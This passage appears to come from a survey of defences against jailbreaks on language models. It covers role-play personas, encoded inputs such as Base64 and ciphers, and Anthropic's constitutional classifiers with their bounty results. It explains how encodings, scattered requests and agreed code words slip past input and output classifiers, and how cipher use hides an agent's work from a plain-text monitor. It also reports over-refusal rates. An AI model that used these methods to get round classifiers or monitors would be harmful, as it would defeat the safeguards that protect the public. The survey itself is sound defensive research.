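| Random changes to the prompt (SmoothLLM) | 33.6% | 24.0% |
| Model checks for harm itself | 21.7% | 8.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.2% | 7.5% |
| DPO and supervised fine-tuning | 9.9% | 7.2% |
| Full method, with the consistency term | 5.4% | 5.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from familiar methods. DPO and supervised fine-tuning together cut the rate on Qwen from 60.1% to 9.9%, and the consistency term removed another 4.5 points, nearly half of what was left. That further reduction is useful, but the paper's theory concerns only this last step.

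The consistency term can only make the model's replies under a persona as safe as its replies to plain requests. On one of the seven sets, undefended Llama gave harmful replies 13.3% of the time without a persona, and the defended model gave them 13.3% of the time with a persona. The training seems to have removed the extra risk from the persona but not the model's original weakness.

The test personas were also weaker than the strongest ones available. On StrongREJECT requests, they succeeded 19.5% of the time against undefended Llama, while personas from the researchers' own search succeeded 63.9% of the time. An adaptive attacker would run a new search against the finished, defended model, but the main results don't include one.

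The defence has moderate side effects. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 5.4% to 9.1% on Qwen and from 12.8% to 17.9% on Llama. Average scores on general tests fell by about two points on Qwen and hardly changed on Llama. Scores on a test of ordinary role-playing also hardly changed on either model, so the defence didn't work by making the models bad at playing characters. A role-playing test with villains would check this more strictly.

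### Training a safe character into the model

*Beyond Refusal Patterns* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) uses role-play as a defence against jailbreaks. The researchers had a language model invent a kind, honest and capable character and answer questions in that role. Most of the questions came from personality and values questionnaires, both in their original form and rewritten as everyday situations. The training data also included 240 jailbreak prompts, each with a refusal in the character's voice. Fine-tuning on the answers, without the character description, teaches the model to respond like the character by default.

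The closest test to role-play puts harmful questions into a mixture of known jailbreak templates. The baseline model was trained on ordinary chat and the same 240 prompts with standard refusals, using almost the same number of tokens. The table gives attack success rates, as scored by MD-Judge, an automated safety model.

| Model | Before | Standard refusals | Safe character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B, base | 53.7% | 26.2% | 27.0% |
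| Gemma 2 2B, base | 76.8% | 3.9% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 66.6% | 30.1% | 13.7% |
| LRC 4B, base | 70.3% | 59.7% | 48.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, chat | 61.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3 4B, chat | 7.2% | 1.3% | 7.2% |

The safe character beat standard refusals on three of the four base models but on neither chat model. On Qwen3 4B it made no difference. Pang and colleagues suggest that a chat model already has a settled way of behaving, which the new character has to displace. Most developers start from a chat model, so the chat-model results are more relevant to them.

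The method did better when the attacker forced the reply to begin with an agreeable sentence. Averaged over three sets of requests, these attacks succeeded on Llama 42.6% of the time with standard refusals and 16.5% with the safe character. On the Qwen 2.5 chat model, however, training with the safe character raised the attack success rate from 22.5% to 28.6%.

Training LRC 4B took under five minutes on one GPU, and general test scores did not fall much. Over-refusal is a bigger drawback. The Llama model with the safe character fully answered only 54% of XSTest's harmless questions, though this is much better than the 30% with standard refusals.

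Adding the everyday situations raised the share of harmless questions that each of the six models answered fully, but it also raised each model's average attack success rate, from 2.6% to 18.8% for LRC 4B. The extra material makes refusals a smaller part of the training data, which may explain both changes. The tests don't show whether a model with one strong character can still play others.

The main experiments on constitutional training and many-shot prompting don't include multi-turn or encoded attacks. The lack of multi-turn attacks is a serious gap for role-play in particular, because an attacker can build up a character over several messages, and role-play was among the more effective multi-turn strategies in SafeDialBench.

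### Constitution-trained models

A constitution can describe a character as well as a set of rules, so constitutional training might make a model harder to talk into another role. *Open Character Training* (2025) used a constitution to train personalities into models, then instructed the models to drop any role-play and answer as their real selves. The trained models kept their personalities better than models that got theirs only from a system prompt, which often reverted to a generic helpful assistant.

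Pang and colleagues also got better results from training than from prompting. On LRC 4B, describing the safe character in the system prompt lowered the average attack success rate from 37.2% to 33.0%, while training the character into the model lowered it to 18.8%.

But *Open Character Training* measured whether personality traits persist, not whether the model gives harmful help. It also instructed the model to stop acting, which is the opposite of what a role-play attack does. So a model could pass that test and still agree to play the retired detective.

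There is little direct evidence on attack success. SecureCAI's 9.1% figure for role-play comes from an unnamed model and judge, and Chowdhury and colleagues' design would give a much better answer. A developer could run its eight combinations on the same model before and after constitutional training, along with the matched harmless requests to detect over-refusal. The results would show whether the principles still affect the reply when the persona, scenario and instruction all conflict with them.

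## Encoded and disguised inputs

A role-play prompt leaves the harmful request in plain words, and the models that Chowdhury and colleagues tested still detected the harm. Encoding changes the text of the request. If a reader uses Morse code to ask the bookshop's assistant for the murderer's name, the assistant can answer only if it can read Morse, and it will refuse reliably only if it recognises the decoded question as one it should refuse.

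This is a case of mismatched generalisation, since pretraining teaches models to read forms of text that safety training leaves out. It suggests a rough formula. If a model understands a share *u* of encoded requests and gives harmful help on a share *c* of those it understands, then

attack success rate ≈ u × c

In an invented example, a weak model understands 10% of encoded harmful requests and complies with 60% of those, so the attack success rate is 6%. A stronger model that understands 80% and complies with 40% of those has a rate of 32%. A third model that understands nearly all of the requests but complies with only 3% has a rate of about 3%. The weak model and the third model look similarly safe, but the weak model will become less safe if it gets better at understanding encoded requests.

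### Forms of disguise

Character encodings and ciphers replace letters by a fixed rule. Some replacements, such as look-alike letters from another alphabet, leave the text readable to a person. Base64, a standard format for sending data as text, is unreadable to most people but common online. An attacker can also invent a cipher and explain it in the prompt.

A request in a rare language needs no decoding key, but the model must have seen enough of the language to understand the request and write a useful answer. In the tests of Safety Context Retrieval, translation was the least successful attack on undefended models, and hiding the request in code or a table was the most successful. Code and tables make the task look technical, such as completing a program or filling in a field, and the harmful content is part of the result.

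An attacker can also split a request into parts that look harmless and ask the model to put them together. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) classes this as cognitive overload, because reassembling the parts draws the model's attention away from the harm. The paper treats encoding as a separate kind of attack, which distorts the surface of a request so that it falls outside what safety training covered. A defender can't counter splitting with a filter that decodes text, because the parts are already ordinary phrases.

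### Small models often fail to read the request

*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) distinguished misreading a request from refusing it. The study put 300 harmful requests into several forms and sent each version once to five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. A much larger model judged most of the replies. The table leaves out a mixed form and the few replies that the judge couldn't classify.

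| Form of the request | Harmful help | Safe reply | Misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 22.9% | 76.9% | 0.3% |
| Emojis added | 20.3% | 79.6% | 0.1% |
| Invisible characters added | 17.2% | 82.1% | 0.7% |
| Look-alike letters | 16.9% | 76.3% | 6.3% |
| Digits in place of letters | 2.4% | 60.4% | 36.5% |
| Base64 | 0.1% | 32.9% | 65.6% |

These models gave almost no harmful help when requests were in Base64, but this is weak evidence of safety because they often misread the requests. Of the 343 requests that had produced harmful help in plain text, the models misread 299 in Base64 and replied safely to only 34. Mistral 7B, which produced 85% of all the harmful replies in the study, said it had decoded a request about ransomware, for example, and then recited the opening of *Hamlet*.

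Maddula counts a short refusal as safe whether or not the model understood the request, so some of the "safe" replies probably came from models that couldn't read it. Llama 3.1 8B replied safely to about 73% of the Base64 requests, yet *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) dropped it from its own Base64 test because the model could not decode the format. But a human annotator agreed with only 19 of 29 of the judge's misreading labels on the most heavily altered forms, so the 65.6% misreading figure may be too high.

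Sending harmless requests in the same encoding as harmful ones shows whether a model refuses a request because of its content or its encoding. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. The table shows the share of requests each model refused in plain text and with look-alike letters.

| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, encoded | Harmless, encoded |
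|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

All four models refused more than 90% of the encoded harmful requests, so they would look about equally safe in an ordinary attack test. But with encoded requests, Llama no longer showed any sign of distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, while Qwen still refused harmful requests three times as often as harmless ones.

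The encoded requests came with a message that announced an encoding and asked the model to work with it. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues put that message around unaltered text, Llama refused 83% of the harmless requests. Qwen refused 12%, almost the same as without the message. Llama had therefore mostly reacted to the announcement, while Qwen's extra refusals came from the altered letters. Results from one encoding do not reliably predict results from another, even on the same model. With a second encoding, which used mathematical bold letters, Llama refused 59% of the harmful requests and 41% of the harmless ones.

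### Alignment methods compared

In *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They sent the 520 AdvBench requests, in their original form and altered in several ways, to seven open models of up to 8 billion parameters. Two of the models had training based on constitutional methods.

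The next table gives the attack success rate, as scored by the MD-Judge model. Every prompt, including the unaltered ones, also contained a protective instruction and a request to open with an agreeable phrase if the model knew the answer. The paper gives some of the rates for unaltered prompts as fractions, which the table converts to percentages to match the paper's other results.

| Model | Training | Unaltered | Base64 | Odd-looking suffix | Emotional pressure |
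|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | SFT and RLHF | 9% | 24% | 11% | 3% |
| Llama 3 8B | SFT and RLHF | 0.1% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | SFT | 57% | 8% | 30% | 91% |
| Zephyr 7B | SFT | 80% | 96% | 96% | 85% |
| Zephyr 7B | SFT, then DPO | 20% | 12% | 12% | 9% |
| Mistral 7B | SFT with constitutional data | 23% | 85% | 43% | 17% |
| Mistral 7B | DPO guided by written principles | 14% | 8% | 7% | 15% |

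Encoding requests in Base64 raised the jailbreak success rate on four models and lowered it on three, so it doesn't consistently make an attack more effective. The two Zephyr models give the cleanest comparison, because they differ only in that one was also trained with DPO. Adding DPO cut the success rate from 80% to 20% on unaltered requests and from 96% to 12% on Base64 requests. This supports training on comparisons between replies as well as on examples of good ones, at least for this model.

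The constitutional models differ just as sharply. Base64 encoding succeeded against the model trained only on examples for 85% of requests, and against the DPO model for 8%. The experiment can't establish that supervised constitutional training offers little protection against encoding or that the comparison stage fixes it, because the models differ in more than the training method and neither has a control trained on the same amount of non-constitutional data.

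These high success rates depend on competing objectives at least as much as on the encoding. The prompts also asked, in plain text, for an agreeable opening, and when Machado and colleagues removed that request, Base64 succeeded less than 1% of the time on every model. Small models often can't decode Base64 at all, and the harmfulness scores don't separate a decoded request from a misread one. A reply that agreed at first and then wandered off topic may have looked harmful to the judge.

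Results from the second judge, Llama Guard, add to the doubt. For what appears to be the same Base64 test on the Zephyr model trained with DPO, the paper reports a success rate of 0.9% in two tables and 61% in another. The study is good evidence that small changes to a prompt can greatly change the success rate, but its figures for particular training methods need independent replication.

### What encoding costs the attacker

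An attacker who gets past a refusal still needs a good answer. Decoding the request takes up some of the model's capacity, and misreading the question can ruin the reply. Souly and colleagues saw this in GPT-4's vacuous answers to requests in Scots Gaelic. The pattern could reassure developers somewhat, because an encoded jailbreak that produced poor answers would do limited damage.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested this on Claude models. They collected 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, mostly from people who had attacked real safeguards. They applied each to five sets of harmless multiple-choice biology questions and calculated the relative loss:

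loss = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak / accuracy without it)

If a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly and the jailbreak lowers this to 60%, the loss is 25%. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking for an answer and kept the best, since a determined attacker would do the same. The table shows their results averaged over the five question sets.

| Model | Accuracy without a jailbreak | Average accuracy with a jailbreak | Relative loss |
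|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.7% |

Jailbreaking reduces accuracy less in stronger models, which also start from a higher accuracy. With maximum thinking, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 scored higher on all five question sets than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. An attacker can therefore lose some accuracy to the jailbreak and still get better answers than the previous year's model normally gives.

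Better decoding explains much of the trend. In a sample of transcripts, Zhu and colleagues found that models that decoded the question correctly were much more likely to answer it well, and that Opus 4.5 could read ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Simple encodings barely reduced the stronger models' performance. Elaborate ones reduced it more, and the loss generally rose with the number of tokens the jailbreak added. Jailbreaks that don't use ciphers, such as role-play, already caused little loss for every model above Haiku.

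Some protection remains on harder tasks. Jailbreaks lowered the models' scores by an average of 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed the least. Even with maximum thinking, Opus 4.6's score fell from 97% to 73% on questions about planning DNA cloning, which account for most of its average loss.

The true losses may be larger than the table shows, because a model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. If every question had four options, guessing would score 25%. Measured from that floor, Haiku lost about 56% of its above-chance accuracy and Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost about 12%. The two-step versions of the test also gave the answer options in plain text, which could help a model that had misread the question. Neither problem reverses the trend, and the gap between the weakest and strongest models stays wide.

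The study covers one family of models, and its harmless questions gave the models no reason to refuse. The figures therefore show what an attacker could get after a successful jailbreak, not how often an encoded request succeeds. Developers can no longer dismiss the danger by assuming that the answers will be poor.

### Simple encodings on newer models

Whether simple encodings still work depends on the model's size as much as its age. Most small open models misread Base64 or refuse it without understanding it, while somewhat larger models are more vulnerable. In the test that excluded Llama, about a fifth of the replies from Qwen 2.5 14B and 32B scored above 0.3 on the StrongREJECT scale, although the average harm was low. This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that encoding worked better on GPT-4 than on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

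The strongest current models can easily read simple encodings, so their safety depends on whether they refuse harmful requests once decoded and whether a filter catches the ones they don't refuse. Zhu and colleagues report that most of their 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current production classifiers. A fixed, well-known encoding is also easy for a developer to test and train against.

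More flexible disguises have remained more effective. *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (2026) found that requests converted into mathematics by fixed rules succeeded at most 22% of the time on older models, while requests converted by a language model still succeeded 13% to 52% of the time on GPT-5. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that frontier models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were still vulnerable to cipher attacks in September 2026. Base64 alone is therefore a poor test of a new model, because the developer may have defended against that encoding without fixing the general weakness.

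### Decoding, training and output checks

The most direct fix is to decode the input and check it again. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) presents a small filter that looks for Base64, decodes it, adds a marker and passes the text to a classifier. The filter takes about 38 milliseconds per prompt and caught every Base64 attack in the paper's test. Without decoding, encoded prompts looked too much like harmless ones for the classifier to detect them effectively.

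The decoder handles only Base64, so it doesn't help the filter with other encodings. A developer can add more decoders, but an attacker can combine encodings or invent one. Encoded passages are also hard to detect. The detection rule printed in the paper accepts any run of four letters or digits, including the word "book", so it would decode ordinary words into nonsense. The working program is presumably stricter, but a rule that is too strict would miss short encoded fragments.

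A capable chat model is a much more flexible decoder. The developer could have it write out the plain meaning of an unusual input, then screen that text before allowing a reply. This requires an extra pass, and the model must transcribe any instructions in the decoded text without following them. It would also do little against requests split into parts unless the model put the parts together.

Training on transformed text aims to fix the chat model itself. Ordinary safety training also helps somewhat with disguised requests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested Tülu 3 at three published stages of training and measured how much more often it refused harmful requests than harmless ones. This difference grew from 55 to 80 percentage points for plain text and from 20 to 46 points for text with look-alike letters. The gains were similar, so the difference was still about 34 points smaller for the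 disguised text.

Adding encoded requests to the training data should narrow that distance for the encodings it includes. It is less certain that the improvement would carry over to a new cipher. Ackerman and Panickssery's defence against many-shot jailbreaking handled invented role tags only after they added some to the training data. The data also needs harmless encoded requests with helpful answers. Otherwise the model may learn to refuse the format, as Llama already seems to, even when a programmer has pasted in an encoded error log.

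Checking the output works without understanding the input, because a harmful answer in plain English looks the same however the attacker phrased the question. Attackers can respond by asking for the answer to be encoded or split into pieces. A strong model can often answer a short question this way with little loss of quality.

Long tasks are harder to hide than single questions. When Zhu and colleagues gave an AI agent an encoded biology task, it decoded the instructions once and did the rest of its work in plain text, where a monitor could have read it. They then gave the agent examples and instructions to keep it writing in cipher throughout. Across nine jailbreaks, five of them ciphers, a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful lost an average of 40% of its normal score, compared with 8% to 15% on single questions. Even with the examples and instructions, it kept to the cipher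 in only 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns, depending on the cipher. But one simple cipher lowered its score by less than 2%, so a monitor that reads only plain text would still miss parts of an answer nearly as good as the model's normal one.

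## Classifiers trained from a constitution

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic trained a filter to identify which replies to block, using examples that a model wrote from a constitution.

### From written rules to a filter

The constitution for chemical weapons lists subjects to block and subjects to allow. The blocked subjects include acquiring restricted chemicals and producing them in quantity. The allowed subjects include school chemistry, common medicines and food preservation, but also harmful subjects unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID. The filter is meant to block only chemical weapons requests, so refusing other harmful requests depends on the chat model's own training.

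Sharma and colleagues turned the lists into a classifier in four steps:

1. A model trained to be helpful but not to refuse writes requests on the subjects in both lists, then writes harmful and harmless replies.
2. A second model removes accidental refusals, which would make the training data worse.
3. Models translate and reword the examples, change the system prompt around them or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes combining several of these changes.
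4. The developer adds a pool of ordinary harmless text and trains the classifier to tell harmful from harmless.

The bookshop assistant's forbidden list might include revealing the culprit, and its allowed list might include discussing clues and recommending novels. If readers found a new way to make the assistant reveal the ending, the developer could add a line to the list and generate new examples without collecting and labelling real ones.

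The allowed list also helps the filter catch harmful content. The researchers set the thresholds to keep false alarms below a fixed limit, and a classifier that mistakes homework questions for weapons questions can meet that limit only if it flags just the most blatant cases. Adding examples from the allowed list improved robustness by more than 40%.

Classifiers performed worse when they were built from a model that already had safety training. Sharma and colleagues suggest that such a model already applies a standard of harm from that training and may, for example, treat any discussion of explosives as forbidden. They therefore started from a base model.

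### Before and after the chat model

The input classifier reads the prompt before the chat model answers. The researchers also trained it to block attempts to set up a code with the model, whatever the coded text contains, because an output classifier may not be able to read a coded reply.

The output classifier reads the reply as the chat model writes it. After every token it estimates the probability that the full reply will be harmful, and the system stops the reply if this exceeds a threshold. The training loss is

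λL_text + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

where *y* is 1 if the full reply is harmful and 0 if not, and *pₜ* is the estimate after token *t*. BCE, binary cross-entropy, is large when the estimate is confident and wrong. L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, which helps prevent overfitting, and λ sets its weight.

The estimate *pₜ* can be the score at one token or the highest score so far. The highest score better matches how the filter works in use, because the system can't undo a decision to stop. If the scores run 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 and the threshold is 0.8, the reply ends at the second token even though the third score would be below the threshold. Training on the highest score alone was unstable, so the researchers began with individual scores and gradually shifted to the highest score.

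An output classifier of this kind can also stop a reply too late. In a test with 10,000 attacks, 117 replies, or about 1.2%, already contained something harmful when the classifier cut them off.

### Universal jailbreaks

Anthropic designed the classifiers mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that reliably get detailed, specific harmful help with the vast majority of requests in a field. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies contrasts them with a single toxic output.

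Sharma and colleagues illustrate the difference with a project of 50 steps that must all succeed. If an unguarded model's answers give a novice a 95% chance at each step, the project succeeds 7.7% of the time. In their example, safeguards leave 60% of the answers intact and halve the detail in the other 40%, which lowers the chance of success at those steps to 50%. The average chance per step is then 77%, and the project succeeds about 0.0002% of the time. A real novice could retry a failed step, so the exact size of the drop means little. But a jailbreak that works on most questions is still much less useful for a long project than one that works on nearly all of them.

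To look for universal jailbreaks, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to people who could get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people took an active part and together spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The most successful person got six answers with detail similar to the unguarded model's, counting all of that person's reports.

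The participants tried escalation, role-play and encoding, among other methods. In the best reports, they mostly reworded a question until it sounded harmless, or prompted very long answers that earned points from the automated grader. Sharma and colleagues think these attacks exploited the grading more than any weakness in the classifiers.

But this prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's public website, so it was far too strict to release. Refusing that much traffic will by itself stop many attacks.

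### Why the baselines differ

Sharma and colleagues then built a less strict version and tested it on synthetic jailbreaks, which they made by combining known and new attack methods. Anthropic's post on *Constitutional Classifiers* says there were 10,000 of these prompts. The researchers also ran a comparison on a random tenth of the prompts from the bounty programme. Language models graded the replies, and the table gives the success rate per attempt in each test.

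| Protection | Synthetic jailbreaks | Bounty prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | Not reported | About 16% |
| Safety training | 86% | About 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | Not reported | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 4.4% | 0.5% |

The safety-trained model looks weak in one column and fairly strong in the other, mainly because of how the researchers chose the prompts. For the synthetic set, they kept only prompts that got harmful help from a model without safety training, so that model would give harmful help close to 100% of the time. They did not filter the bounty sample this way, and the same model gave harmful help only 16% of the time, which is roughly the ceiling for this sample. Sharma and colleagues think the rate is low because participants often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the safeguards, so even a full answer was not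 what the grader was looking for.

The grading also differed between bounty and synthetic prompts. A bounty prompt succeeded if the reply had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's reply, while a synthetic prompt succeeded if the reply covered at least a quarter of the topics, including at least two harmful ones.

The two tests give similar results when we count only attacks that could work on an unprotected model. About 86% of these attacks in the synthetic test and 14 of 16 (88%) in the bounty test still worked after safety training. The classifiers then blocked 95% of the remaining successful attacks in the synthetic test and 96% in the bounty test. The bounty figures are rounded, so the match is partly luck.

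The fall from 16% to 14% shows that safety training stopped few of the prompts that determined attackers wrote for a guarded system. These attackers had little reason to send plain requests, which safety training stops best, so the small fall doesn't show that the training is nearly useless. The comparison also can't isolate what a constitution adds, because it covers all of Claude's safety training, and Anthropic describes training on principles as only one of the techniques it has used. The researchers added the classifiers to a model that already had safety training, so the results don't show that classifiers can replace it.

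### Larger classifiers and more varied data

Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers of five sizes on the same data. Larger ones caught more attacks at the same false-alarm rate, and larger input classifiers also lost less accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of attack. More training data helped substantially. More kinds of transformation generally helped too, which fits the idea that safety training fails where its data has gaps.

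The output classifiers did better on attacks whose disguises were missing from the training data than on familiar ones. The researchers suggest this is because an unfamiliar disguise changes the request but not necessarily the reply, and because the more unusual disguises tended to produce poor replies that looked suspicious.

Prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 32 labelled examples to act as a classifier protected against jailbreaks less well than using classifiers trained from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. Adding more examples to the prompt generally improved protection but made every check longer.

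### The cost in refusals and computation

The less strict version refused about 19 more of 5,000 real conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points that was not statistically significant. It also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

People who ask about chemistry would notice the filter more. The model itself refused 3.6% of harmless chemistry questions from real users, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The false-alarm rate was 26% on graduate-level chemistry questions from the GPQA test, compared with 1.5% on an easier exam. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the smaller ones weren't good enough at chemistry. A company that serves research chemists should measure refusals on their questions, because an average over all traffic would hide most of the problem.

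### Gaps between the two classifiers

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a model guarded by classifiers for a week. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did after that. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case. The most successful strategies included ciphers, role-play and substitute words.

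An automated grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the week. Both made the task easier than a real attack, but a real attacker can keep trying for longer than a week.

Government testers found further universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, which had access to several versions of the classifiers. One of their attacks led Anthropic to redesign the system instead of patching the weakness it exploited.

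*Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), groups the remaining weaknesses into two kinds. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a request through a longer harmless text, so that each piece looks harmless to the input classifier, and has the model put them together. In output obfuscation, the attacker gets the model to disguise its reply, for example with substitute words or a riddle. If a reader and the bookshop's assistant agree to call each suspect by the name of a flower, an output classifier that checks only the reply will find nothing to block in "it was the tulip".

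Both attacks exploit the separation between the classifiers. The input classifier checks only the prompt, which sets up the code, and the output classifier checks only the answer.

These disguises can also make answers worse. Two attacks that split up the request and disguised the output lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% with one attack and 49% with the other. This large difference suggests that attackers could find other versions that reduce accuracy less. Zhu and colleagues' results on newer Claude models also suggest this.

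### Judging the exchange as a whole

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then checks the reply in the context of the prompt. In the bookshop example, its input would include both the agreement about flowers and the tulip. Reconstruction attacks also become easier to detect, because the reply often combines the scattered pieces into something that resembles a cipher.

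The new classifier needed about 50% more computation than the previous pair. To reduce this, the researchers first run a classifier that needs less computation. It checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the new classifier, which makes the final decision. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little extra computation but doesn't cause a refusal, so the first stage can be oversensitive.

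If the first classifier uses a third as much compute as the second and passes on 10% of traffic, the total is 1/3 + 0.1, or 43% of the compute needed to run the second on everything. The cascade, newer models and more efficient software together reduced the system's compute by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier alone.

The final version replaces the first stage with a probe on the chat model's own activations. At each token *t*, the probe calculates

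pₜ = σ(w · aₜ + b)

where *aₜ* contains the activations from every layer, *w* and *b* are learned numbers, and σ converts the result into a probability. The chat model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the cost.

The probe is trained on labels that cover a whole exchange, but a harmful reply may begin with several harmless sentences, and a simple loss would push the probe to score those as harmful too. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the raw scores *z* over 16 tokens and weight the loss at each position in proportion to exp(*z*/τ), where τ sets how strongly the high scores dominate. If a short reply had average scores of −3, −3 and 2, and τ were 1, the third position would receive about 99% of the weight, so the probe could score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises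 any confident false alarm, which would have cut off a good answer.

When the probe's score is high enough, the system runs the second classifier and combines the two raw scores:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

For instance, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 give −0.25, so a fairly confident classifier can outweigh a probe that flags the exchange. The combination did better than either part alone on about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges. The probe and the classifier disagreed more than two separate classifiers did, so one often caught what the other missed.

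The probe also partly addresses Wei and colleagues' concern about filters less sophisticated than the model they protect, because it uses the chat model's own internal activations. Anthropic says attackers will find these harder to manipulate than the model's final output. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found that probes trained on single-turn examples classified harmful replies reached by escalation as harmless, so a probe still needs training data that covers the attacks it will face.

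### Results of the January 2026 version

Anthropic ran a new bounty programme for each version, with eight questions about the same four kinds of weapon. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got answers to more than five questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. The table shows compute use relative to the older pair of classifiers.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Relative cost | Live traffic refused |
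|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is the lower cost. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The evidence for better protection is weaker, because the counts are small. The final system had one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest. If the two were equally easy to break, a result at least this favourable to the final system would happen by chance about 15% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 in 993,000, and the equivalent chance for them is a little under 5%. Judging the whole exchange probably helps, but there are too few vulnerabilities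 to rank the newer versions reliably. Anthropic also changed some of the questions and rewards between programmes, and the systems guarded different models.

Refusals fell by less than the 87% that Anthropic reports in its summary. In the table, the newest system refused about a third less often than the oldest, but more often than the two versions in between. The 87% is the drop from 0.38% to 0.05%. The first figure is an increase in refusals, measured on a small sample with a different constitution. The second is the share of all queries refused during a month of running the final system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's live traffic, so some of those refusals may have been correct.

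Participants found four attacks that got the oldest system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. They found one such attack on the exchange classifier, after about 100 hours of work. No one in the bounty programme found an attack on the two-stage cascade that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's on every question, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with considerable effort and automated tools.

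Attackers spent 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. That is a good result, but the public spent more than twice as many hours on the 2025 demonstration, and the first universal jailbreak appeared only near the end. Participants in the same kind of bounty programme also missed universal jailbreaks in the two-stage cascade.

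### Narrow topics and other kinds of access

The strongest results cover a few kinds of weapon and don't apply to fraud, hacking or harassment. A developer could write a constitution for those subjects, but harmful and harmless content may be harder to tell apart. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, experts needed about five hours to develop a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one model, and ten minutes for another kind of misuse on the same model. The institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. Still, the time needed for biological misuse rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart, so extra safeguards can make attacks take much longer.

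The success rates for the 2025 classifiers also combine many kinds of attack, so they don't show how much the classifiers help against each of escalation, role-play and encoding. A developer would need to know this to compare the classifiers with constitutional training or refusal examples.

Anthropic designed the classifiers, chose the questions, ran the bounty programmes and graded the answers. The government tests provide an outside check on whether universal jailbreaks exist, but not on the success rates or refusal figures. Anthropic has not released the classifiers, so other researchers can't repeat the measurements.

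*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents an open alternative from the company Astroware AI. Its constitution has 46 policies divided into 2,940 subcategories. For every harmful subcategory, a model writes harmful requests and matching harmless ones with similar vocabulary, so the classifier can't rely on alarming words. Across seven public test sets, the smaller of its two versions missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. The false-alarm rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%, because public test sets contain far more borderline prompts than live traffic.

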